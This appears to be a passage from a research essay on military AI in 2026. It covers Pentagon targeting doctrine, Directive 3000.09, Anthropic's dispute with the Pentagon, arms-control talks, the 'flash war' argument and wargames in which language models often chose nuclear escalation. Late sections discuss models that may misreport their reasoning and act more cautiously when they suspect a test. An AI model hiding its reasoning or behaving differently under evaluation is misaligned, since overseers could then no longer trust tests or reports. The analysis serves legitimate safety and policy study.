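In March 2026 the deputy defense secretary, Steve Feinberg, decided to make Maven a "program of record", which gives it stable funding, according to Bloomberg's *Pentagon to Push AI Battlefield Integration With Focus on Maven* (2026). Every American combatant command already used it.

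The Pentagon may since have made a more important change. SoftwareSeni's *Who Is Accountable When AI Picks the Target?* relays a Bloomberg report that the Pentagon approved new targeting doctrine in April 2026 without announcing it. A commander would supervise AI-generated strikes and could veto them, instead of approving each one in advance, which would move the person from "in the loop" to "on the loop". But the Pentagon has not released the text, and the second-hand summary may well have left out a qualification.

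### Evidence while the records stay secret

In spring 2026, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth told senators that "humans make decisions" and that AI was "not making lethal decisions". Such official statements are good evidence of who holds formal authority, but not of who has real control.

Journalists can reach the people who did the work, but those people choose to talk, often because they are proud or ashamed of a system, and readers cannot check how much they saw. A claim can also seem better supported than it is when several sources repeat it. For example, the comparison of 20 people with 2,000 appears in Army Times and in Kahn and colleagues' article, but both took it from Probasco.

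Outsiders may learn little even about a notorious mistake, such as the American strike on a primary school in Minab, Iran, on the first day of the war. Iranian state media reported that the strike killed at least 168 children. A preliminary US inquiry attributed it to an outdated intelligence label on the building, according to Just Security. The New Arab's *US ignored intelligence warnings before deadly Minab school strike, report reveals* (2026), citing CNN, reports that officials ignored warnings in the targeting software to recheck old intelligence. Nobody has publicly established that AI recommended the school, so the strike is not evidence of automation bias. In early July, more than 120 days after the strike, the Associated Press (2026) found that the Pentagon had still not released its findings.

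### What Directive 3000.09 requires

The directive mainly requires "appropriate" human judgment. A 2018 American government paper, quoted by the Congressional Research Service, calls "appropriate" a flexible term whose meaning can differ between weapons, missions and even functions of one weapon. People need not control the weapon by hand, but they must decide how, when, where and why to use it, with appropriate care and in line with the law of war and the rules of engagement.

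The directive's more concrete requirements concern design and training. Trained operators must be able to understand the controls, and the services must teach them what the weapon can and cannot do. Testers must try the weapon in realistic conditions against an enemy who adapts. The weapon must finish its attack within the time and area the commander intended. If it cannot, it must stop or get further instructions.

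Systems that learn are much harder to test. If learning changes how a weapon operates, the Pentagon must test it again. The Department of Defense's *DoDD 3000.09 ("Autonomy in weapon systems")* also requires a new senior review of an approved weapon if its algorithms, targets, surroundings or expected countermeasures change so much that the old approval no longer covers it. A drone maker fighting jammers may want to change its software every few weeks. Officials must then decide which changes need a new review, and a strict standard could leave soldiers with software that the enemy has already learned to defeat.

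According to a summary by AGORA, a database of AI laws, the defence act for fiscal 2026 requires the Pentagon to tell Congress within 30 days whenever the deputy secretary waives senior review. The Pentagon must explain the reason, describe the weapon and state how long the waiver should last.

The directive covers only weapons, so Maven seems to fall outside it, although it can influence far more attacks than any single missile. CSIS's *Defining Autonomy* proposes treating the whole chain from detection to strike as a weapon system. That would bring systems like Maven under the directive, but it could also require senior review for a large amount of ordinary office software.

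Officers have often misread the directive as a ban. In February 2021 Colonel Marc Pelini, who worked on defences against drones, said that policy required a person to authorise each engagement, and CSIS's *DOD Is Updating Its Decade-Old Autonomous Weapons Policy, but Confusion Remains Widespread* replied that no such requirement existed. The former official in War on the Rocks says many people in the Pentagon believed the same as Pelini. According to DefenseScoop (2023), a spokesperson said in March 2019 that no weapon had yet needed the senior review. Officers might have refrained from proposing autonomous weapons because they distrusted them, had no use for them, or thought the rules forbade them. Someone studying only which weapons the United States fielded could mistake a belief that the rules forbade them for distrust.

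In June, the White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026) ordered a rewrite of the directive by 3 September and a review of it every year. No new version appears to have become public by early December. The law requires the Pentagon to notify Congress's defence committees of any change within 30 days, but not to publish it.

Congress was working on its own rules. Arms Control Today reports that the Senate committee's draft would put the review process into law and require records of failures and unintended behaviour. The records would also cover near misses, which accident inquiries leave out. The draft also proposed a command for robotics and autonomous systems. The House committee's version was less specific and left more to the Pentagon.

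Hegseth announced a similar body, the Autonomous Warfare Command, on 30 September. Vincent (2026) reports in *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command* that an internal memo of 30 November set its start date as 1 October 2027. A civilian leader forcing change on the services fits Posen's theory of military innovation. But under the memo, the services must also create career fields for robotics, and a four-star officer is to head the command. Rosen thought such paths to promotion were necessary for innovation, and if he was right, the new careers will matter more than the deadline.

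### A supplier that refused

On 9 January 2026 Hegseth ordered companies selling AI models to the Pentagon to accept "any lawful use" of them. American policy does not prohibit autonomous weapons, so the phrase would cover using the models in those weapons. Anthropic, which makes Claude, rejected contract changes that would have removed its safeguards against use in fully autonomous weapons and domestic mass surveillance. It said current models were not reliable enough to control such weapons.

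The Pentagon responded in February and March with what Arms Control Today calls unprecedented coercive actions, including a move to label Anthropic a risk to the military's supply chain. Anthropic sued in March. Hegseth called its chief executive an "ideological lunatic". Meanwhile, the war with Iran had begun, and Claude was helping to flag targets. Anthropic had refused to let Claude fire weapons without human oversight, but had not objected to it recommending targets for people to strike.

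The theories of military organizations described earlier were not written for a case like this, in which the resistance came from a contractor rather than a military service or an operator. The Pentagon can reasonably argue that elected leaders and the officers under them answer for how the country fights, and that a contractor that can forbid a lawful use has gained part of their authority without that responsibility. In 1956, General Partridge made the related claim that the right to control a missile battery included the right to choose its computer.

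However, a supplier may know better than its customer where a system fails. Parnas resigned over missile defence software for a similar reason, and Patriot's crews would have benefited from hearing more about its classification errors. A company can also have less noble motives, such as pleasing its staff or protecting its reputation. Anthropic's willingness to risk government business is some evidence that it meant what it said, but doesn't show that it was right about the technology.

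To prevent a repeat, the June memorandum ordered agencies to ensure that no company could disable or restrict an AI system that American forces depend on. It also ordered them to end contracts with companies that repeatedly acted against its policies, with waivers of up to a year, and to bring in advanced models from several vendors. This last requirement may reduce suppliers' leverage the most, because one firm's refusal can delay a military only while its product is hard to replace. When Google left Maven, other companies did the work.

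### The talks at the United Nations

Governments have discussed autonomous weapons since 2014 under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a treaty that restricts arms such as landmines and blinding lasers. A formal group of government experts took over the talks in 2017. About 30 countries and 165 non-governmental organizations have called for a ban, which the United States does not support. The expert group decides by consensus, so a single state can block an agreement.

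In September 2025, 42 states declared that the group's draft text was a good enough basis for negotiations. The May 2025 draft included a duty to detect, correct or reduce automation bias "as much as possible". The group was due to report to a conference of the treaty's members in November 2026, but even if every state accepted the report, they would still have to negotiate any binding rules.

A separate American-led declaration on responsible military AI had 58 supporters by November 2024, but it is not binding. Even close allies use different standards. The Cove, an Australian Army website, compares the American wording with Britain's "appropriate human oversight" and NATO's "appropriate levels of judgment and care". A drone with final guidance could probably meet all three standards. Lavender with a 20-second check might formally meet them too, because none specifies how long a person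 must spend checking or what they must know.

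## What the record predicts for advanced AI

The cases so far support predictions about particular conditions, but not a forecast that covers all military AI. A navy facing low, fast missiles has different reasons to delegate decisions from an army that spends weeks choosing targets. The five predictions below concern general AI models, such as large language models, which one organization can use for many tasks, from summarising intelligence to drafting a plan of attack.

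| Prediction | An observation that would count against it |
|---|---|
| Armed forces first let AI act without approval where time is short and targets are unambiguous | A force lets a model attack people or buildings without approval but still requires approval for shots at incoming missiles |
| Success in one task leads a force to give the machine authority in less suitable ones | A force keeps a successful system to its original task for ten years, although users want more and no law forbids it |
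| After an accident, a force withdraws only part of the machine's authority and often restores it | A force permanently abolishes an automatic mode after an accident |
| Formal human approval lasts longer than real control | Staff working at wartime pace keep rejecting most of the errors that trainers plant, even after years of using the model |
| People resist most when a machine threatens their profession's central task | Commanders willingly hand over decisions while supply and maintenance staff resist |

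### How well the cases support the predictions

Phalanx and Patriot's ballistic missile mode fit the prediction that militaries hand over decisions when time is short and targets are clear. Language models in systems such as Maven instead help with intelligence and planning, where staff have more time and the targets are less clear. This is consistent with the prediction only because a person still formally decides. The prediction therefore covers the authority to act, but not influence over the people who have that authority.

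*A Stable Nuclear Future?* (Horowitz, Scharre and Velez-Green, 2019) predicts that states will accept riskier automation of their nuclear forces when they fear that an enemy's first strike could destroy their ability to retaliate. A regime that fears a coup might also automate its nuclear forces to keep control among a few trusted people. The Soviet Perimeter system fits the first motive, although Soviet leaders probably kept people in the launch process. The paper also says that cautious government bureaucracies are unlikely to lead the adoption of machine learning for high-risk work. No state is publicly known to have given a learned system control over a nuclear launch, but by 2026 the Pentagon was using a language model to flag targets in a war.

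Patriot's automatic mode and the Navy's decision to move the firing key to NTDS are both cases of a military giving an automated system more authority after a success. Aegis is a counterexample. Its crews could limit automatic fire to a few kinds of track, and keeping a person in the loop was still standard in peacetime 36 years after the first ship entered service. Such limits are harder to keep with general models. Moving the firing key required new consoles and a board's approval, but a headquarters can change a model's instructions so that it recommends attacks instead of summarising reports. That change may happen without a purchase or design review where someone would have to consider it.

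Patriot is the only clear case here of a service losing authority after an accident. The Air Force took back the right to fire but left the automatic mode in the software. Hawley reported that similar restrictions were still in place almost 14 years later, so "partial" describes the withdrawal much better than "temporary". The Air Force could impose the restrictions because it controlled air operations and did not depend on Patriot the way the Army did. A service that owns an AI model and relies on it has less reason to restrict it. It may also be less able to, because a headquarters that now does with 20 people what once took 2,000 could not quickly train the missing staff if it switched the model off.

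The crew that shot down the Tornado approved a decision they could hardly judge, as did the analysts who reportedly spent 20 seconds on a name from Lavender. But navies openly gave up approving each shot when they put Phalanx in automatic, because nobody could have approved the shots in time. The targeting doctrine that the Pentagon reportedly adopted in April 2026 would also replace approval with a veto. If staff could still have judged strikes properly under that doctrine, the Pentagon would have given up formal approval before it lost real control, which is the reverse of the predicted order.

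The captains who threatened to leave NTDS switched off were defending the central task of their profession. F-16 pilots accepted automatic collision avoidance, which took away almost none of their control. This suggests that commanders will accept a general model that takes over much of their staff's planning but resist one that issues orders. Staff officers may object to the planning model more than their commanders do, but they have less power to refuse it.

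### The argument from competition

A more sweeping prediction is that militaries will cede command to AI whatever military professionals prefer. *An Overview of Catastrophic AI Risks* (Hendrycks, Mazeika and Woodside, 2023) illustrates this with a story. Officials ask AI systems for plans, find them better than their own, and give the systems more influence. A new weapon then shortens the time for responding to an attack, so leaders automate retaliation. They would rather every country automated less, but they do not trust their rivals to hold back. Eventually a system mistakenly detects an attack and retaliates, and the other side's systems respond before anyone understands what went wrong.

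Hendrycks and his co-authors call this a "flash war", after the stock market's Flash Crash of 2010, in which trading algorithms amplified an ordinary fluctuation and the market lost a trillion dollars in value within minutes. Unlike the market's losses, which were soon reversed, deaths in a war would be permanent. The argument has four premises, and the historical record supports some of them better than others.

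AI is plainly faster than people at many single tasks. In 2020 an AI system beat an experienced F-16 pilot 5–0 in simulated dogfights. But speeding up one step does not necessarily speed up the whole process. SAGE's computer would have fallen behind in the kind of mass raid the Air Force bought it to handle, and Maven produced more targets, which required more people to review them.

The argument also assumes that speed decides who wins, as it often does when a missile is seconds from a ship. Nuclear strategy is the main counterexample, because a country whose forces can survive an attack gains little by replying within minutes. Hendrycks and his co-authors cite Petrov's false alarm as a case in which an AI might have started a war, and claim that Soviet protocol called for a counterstrike. But Podvig presents evidence that Soviet leaders would normally have waited for nuclear explosions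 before retaliating, so the episode also shows a state choosing to be slower. Lindsay jokes in *War Is from Mars, AI Is from Venus* that war at machine speed is "just 10 years away, and it always will be". That is fair about whole wars, but automatic guns have operated at machine speed since 1980.

It is less certain whether rivals will hold back. Russia and Ukraine have both fielded drones that can finish an attack after losing their pilot's signal, and in the Cold War both superpowers built arsenals that frightened their own leaders. Yet the Soviet Union probably rejected an automatic nuclear trigger, and the United States withdrew its ship-hunting Tomahawk after the Soviet fleet stopped going to sea in large numbers. *The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark* (Jensen, Reynolds and colleagues, 2026) reports that seven of the nine nuclear-armed states have said in some form that humans will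 keep control of decisions to use nuclear weapons. These promises show that leaders see a reason to reassure one another, but rivals cannot easily verify them.

Hendrycks and his co-authors illustrate how competition could override caution by imagining leaders who accept a 10 percent chance of human extinction to avoid a 99 percent chance of losing a war. Suppose two equal rivals each have a 50 percent chance of losing if both automate or neither does, but a side that doesn't automate has a 99 percent chance of losing if its rival does. Each automated force also has a 10 percent chance of causing a catastrophe for both countries. If leaders consider the catastrophe between half as bad and about five times as bad as defeat, each side does better by automating, regardless of what the other does, but both end up worse off than if neither had automated. If they consider it more than about 5.4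 times as bad, neither side should automate, even if its rival does.

Most people would put extinction far above that threshold. The trap therefore mainly catches leaders who think defeat is almost as bad as extinction, or who think the risk of catastrophe is much lower than 10 percent. The second error seems more likely, since the Army believed Patriot would not mistake an aircraft for a missile.

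Finally, competition is a strong reason to remove human checks only if they put a military at a serious disadvantage. The Air Force's restriction on Patriot came close to a ban on firing at ballistic missiles, so it severely weakened the defence against them. In planning, the disadvantage can be small. If a staff needs 72 hours to prepare a plan and a model needs one, adding an hour of human review still makes planning 36 times faster. A rival that skips the review could plan twice as fast again, but that matters only if the extra hour changes the outcome. Competition is therefore a strong argument for automating missile defence but a much weaker one for ceding command of a campaign.

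### Does cheap prediction make judgment more valuable?

In *Artificial Intelligence in War* (2020), Lindsay and the economist Avi Goldfarb expect AI to make people more important in war. They divide a decision into data, prediction, judgment and action. Industrial weapons automated much of the action and digital sensors much of the data collection, and each change created more work for people elsewhere in the process. AI now makes prediction easier. Just as cheaper bread leads people to buy more butter, an army with more predictions needs more people to decide what to do about them.

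| | Plentiful data | Sparse data |
|---|---|---|
| Clear goals | Machines do well, as in logistics | Machines are risky, as in targeting errors |
| Difficult judgment | People and machines work together, as in intelligence and planning | People do better, as in strategy and command |

Automation moves power upward if leaders can state their judgment in advance, because one commander's choice can then govern thousands of automated actions. Otherwise, junior soldiers have to make more of the judgments themselves. Goldfarb and Lindsay imagined a corporal who understands local politics and can reprogram the system when it fails. They also expected enemies to attack this human judgment with disinformation and political controversy, which could make wars longer and less decisive.

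The models of 2026 weaken part of this argument. They can write and repair software, so the corporal has less need to be a programmer. They can also attempt an unfamiliar task without thousands of examples of it, although they still cannot determine where a hidden enemy is. More importantly, they recommend actions, which requires weighing one harm against another. When Jensen and his co-authors asked eight models to advise China in a crisis and let them reject the listed options, a quarter of the responses cited China's policy of not using nuclear weapons first. A commander who accepts such advice without setting their own priorities has let the model supply the judgment as well as the prediction, even if the advice could be called a prediction of what Chinese leaders would value. An article on CSIS's nuclear policy site similarly forecasts that the line between machine prediction and human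 judgment will become less clear.

Better machine prediction raises the demand for human judgment only while machines cannot make acceptable judgments themselves. Goldfarb and Lindsay can still reply that the choice of war aims belongs to people who answer to a country's citizens, however good a model's advice may be. That argument concerns who is entitled to decide, and it does not establish that those people will keep real control.

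The history of Patriot suggests a more serious weakness, which does not depend on recent progress. Automation made the crew's judgment more important, because it left them the rare cases that the computer got wrong, but the Army cut their training and experience. An army can therefore fail to invest in its crews' judgment even when automation makes that judgment more valuable.

### What changes when the machine is a general model

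Most systems in the historical record followed written rules within a narrow task. Horowitz and his co-authors note that such systems can be very reliable in predictable settings but often perform poorly in new ones. Learned systems can also fail when an enemy corrupts their training data or designs an input to fool them.

General models could avoid some of the failures of rule-based weapons. Patriot's rules did not take into account that two Tornados were returning to base, but a language model with access to the right messages could have read the flight schedule and warned the Patriot crew. Experience with rule-based weapons may therefore lead people to underestimate how well general models handle unusual cases.

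Their failures are harder to anticipate, however. A rule-based system tested repeatedly on the same radar track should classify it the same way each time. Jensen and his co-authors asked each model every question five times, and all five answers agreed on only 43 percent of the escalation questions. On 24 percent, the same model chose a nuclear option in some runs and a non-nuclear one in others. Some of this variation came from the test, which shuffled the options and used a setting that allows answers to vary. A military could choose a more repeatable setting, but the model might then repeat a bad answer.

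An Aegis console showed the crew of *Vincennes* an aircraft's altitude. A language model can present such data and also write a persuasive case for firing. A careful reviewer can check the model's reasons, but Livermore analysts Dustin League and William Dawson caution in *Where Does AI Escalation Come From?* (2026) that models can misreport their own reasoning and present errors with great confidence. An officer who finds the explanation convincing may never look at the data behind it.

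Militaries have usually granted systems authority after testing them, but tests may be less reliable for advanced AI. A language model might recognise a test from its wording and behave more cautiously than it would in operation, which Patriot's computer could not do.

Suppose a model suspected it was being tested in 96 percent of 500 military trials. Only the other 20 would show how it behaves without that suspicion. Even if it never failed in those 20, its failure rate when unsuspecting could still be as high as about 14 percent, at the usual 95 percent confidence. This matters only if the model behaves differently when it suspects a test. A model that is equally suspicious in a real war might behave as it did in the trials, but it might also treat the war as an exercise. *Loss of Oversight*, by Taylor, Heitmann and colleagues, describes safety as depending increasingly on monitoring systems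 in use and investigating incidents, as well as on auditing systems beforehand. A military that relied mainly on trials before deployment would lack the monitoring and the investigations.

Advanced AI most resembles older automated weapons in how organizations manage it. Adopting a general-purpose AI model does not change how often an army rotates its trained staff, whether a service shares reports of errors, or who faces an inquiry. Those practices shaped the results with Patriot and Aegis, and they could also shape the results with advanced AI.

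### Crises played by language models

In *AI Arms and Influence*, Payne (2026) had three language models, GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash, play the leaders of rival nuclear powers. They played 21 games against one another and against copies of themselves, totalling 329 turns. Each turn, both players assessed the situation, predicted the opponent's move, announced an intention and secretly chose an action, which could differ from the announcement. The 30 options ranged from surrender to all-out nuclear war.

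At least one side used tactical nuclear weapons, meaning smaller ones for the battlefield, in 95 percent of the games. No model chose any of the eight options that involved a concession. Three games reached all-out nuclear war, two of them because of a rule that simulated accidents by sometimes replacing a player's move with a more aggressive one. Accidents happened in 86 percent of the games, so they may also have raised the figure for tactical weapons.

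GPT-5.2 crossed the tactical nuclear threshold in 17 percent of its games without a deadline and in all of its games with one. Payne acknowledges that the games with deadlines also used different scenarios, so he cannot fully separate the effect of the deadlines from that of the scenarios. Still, a military that tested the model only in crises without deadlines would have overestimated its restraint.

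Jensen and his co-authors found much less nuclear use. They gave eight American and Chinese models 151 scenarios written by experts, 76 of them about escalation, and collected about 380,000 answers. Every model chose to use nuclear weapons in fewer than 2 percent of its answers on escalation, but chose to threaten their use in 8 to 22 percent.

The two results conflict less than they seem to, because Payne's is a share of games and the other is a share of single answers. Payne's games averaged about 16 turns, and both players made one choice per turn. If each choice had an independent 2 percent chance of being nuclear use, about 47 percent of games would include it. That is only half the share Payne found, so something else in the games must also have encouraged escalation.

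The goal that designers set may affect whether models use nuclear weapons. League and Dawson ran three versions of a border crisis, with only a few runs of each. In the first two, the models chose their own aims and found ways to avoid war, even after one side received new tactical nuclear weapons. In the third, the designers told that side to settle the dispute on its own terms, and nuclear use followed. Unlike Payne's models, theirs also wrote their moves freely instead of choosing from a menu. League and Dawson do not know which difference from Payne's design mattered.

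Panda and Reddie (2026), in *I'm Sorry, Dave. I'm Afraid I Can't De-escalate*, suspect the training data instead. The published literature on nuclear strategy covers threats and resolve much more than accepting defeat or ending a war. Governments also exaggerate their willingness to use nuclear weapons in public, while officials' private discussions of their doubts rarely become training data.

Other results also vary with the design of the study. Jensen and his co-authors found that models chose nuclear options in 31 percent of answers when advising North Korea and 10 percent when advising the United States. *Managing Escalation in Off-the-Shelf Large Language Models* (2025) summarises an earlier set of scenarios in which models were most aggressive when playing the United States. *Don't Want Your LLM to Recommend Nuclear Strike?* (2026) reports that some models recommended a nuclear strike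 far less often when they reasoned in Japanese. *AI Will Not Start Nuclear War*, written by an analyst for the British think tank RUSI, reports simulations in which nuclear use usually stayed limited and stalemate was the most common result.

Comparisons with people are rarer. *Human vs. Machine* (2024) compared older models with 107 national security experts in a fictional crisis between the United States and China. The models and the experts agreed on about half of 21 possible actions, and the models' aggressiveness depended on their instructions. *LLMs as Strategic Actors* (Solopova, Skorik and colleagues, 2026) compared six newer models with groups of students in four exercises. The models matched the students' choices 25 to 54 percent of the time in the first round and 16 to 33 percent in the second. Each choice had three to six options, so random picks would have matched 17 to 33 percent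 of the time, and by the second round the models matched the students little more often than that. The low agreement does not show that either the models or the students chose badly.

Human players can also escalate to disaster. The European Leadership Network's *Play to prevent* (2025) describes Proud Prophet, a 1983 American wargame that ended in a simulated nuclear exchange. The result shocked the participants and helped weaken the belief that leaders could control nuclear escalation. So if models start a war in a simulation, that does not show that people would have avoided one.

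These simulations are weak evidence about how a military would use AI. Patriot's failures in 2003 involved missing codes, poor training and an order that didn't mean what the speaker intended, and none of these problems arises when two models choose from a menu. The models also have no careers to protect and no rival service that can take away their authority. Panda and Reddie argue that such games produce data about language models, and that studying human decisions requires human players.

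In *Playing the Adversary* (2026), a wargame run by NSI, a George Mason University institute, NATO defence attachés played five turns against an AI acting as Russia. Specialists on Russia who had not taken part also judged how plausible the AI's behaviour was. The game put people back into the crisis, but as the model's opponents, whereas a planning staff would have to decide how far to trust it as an adviser.
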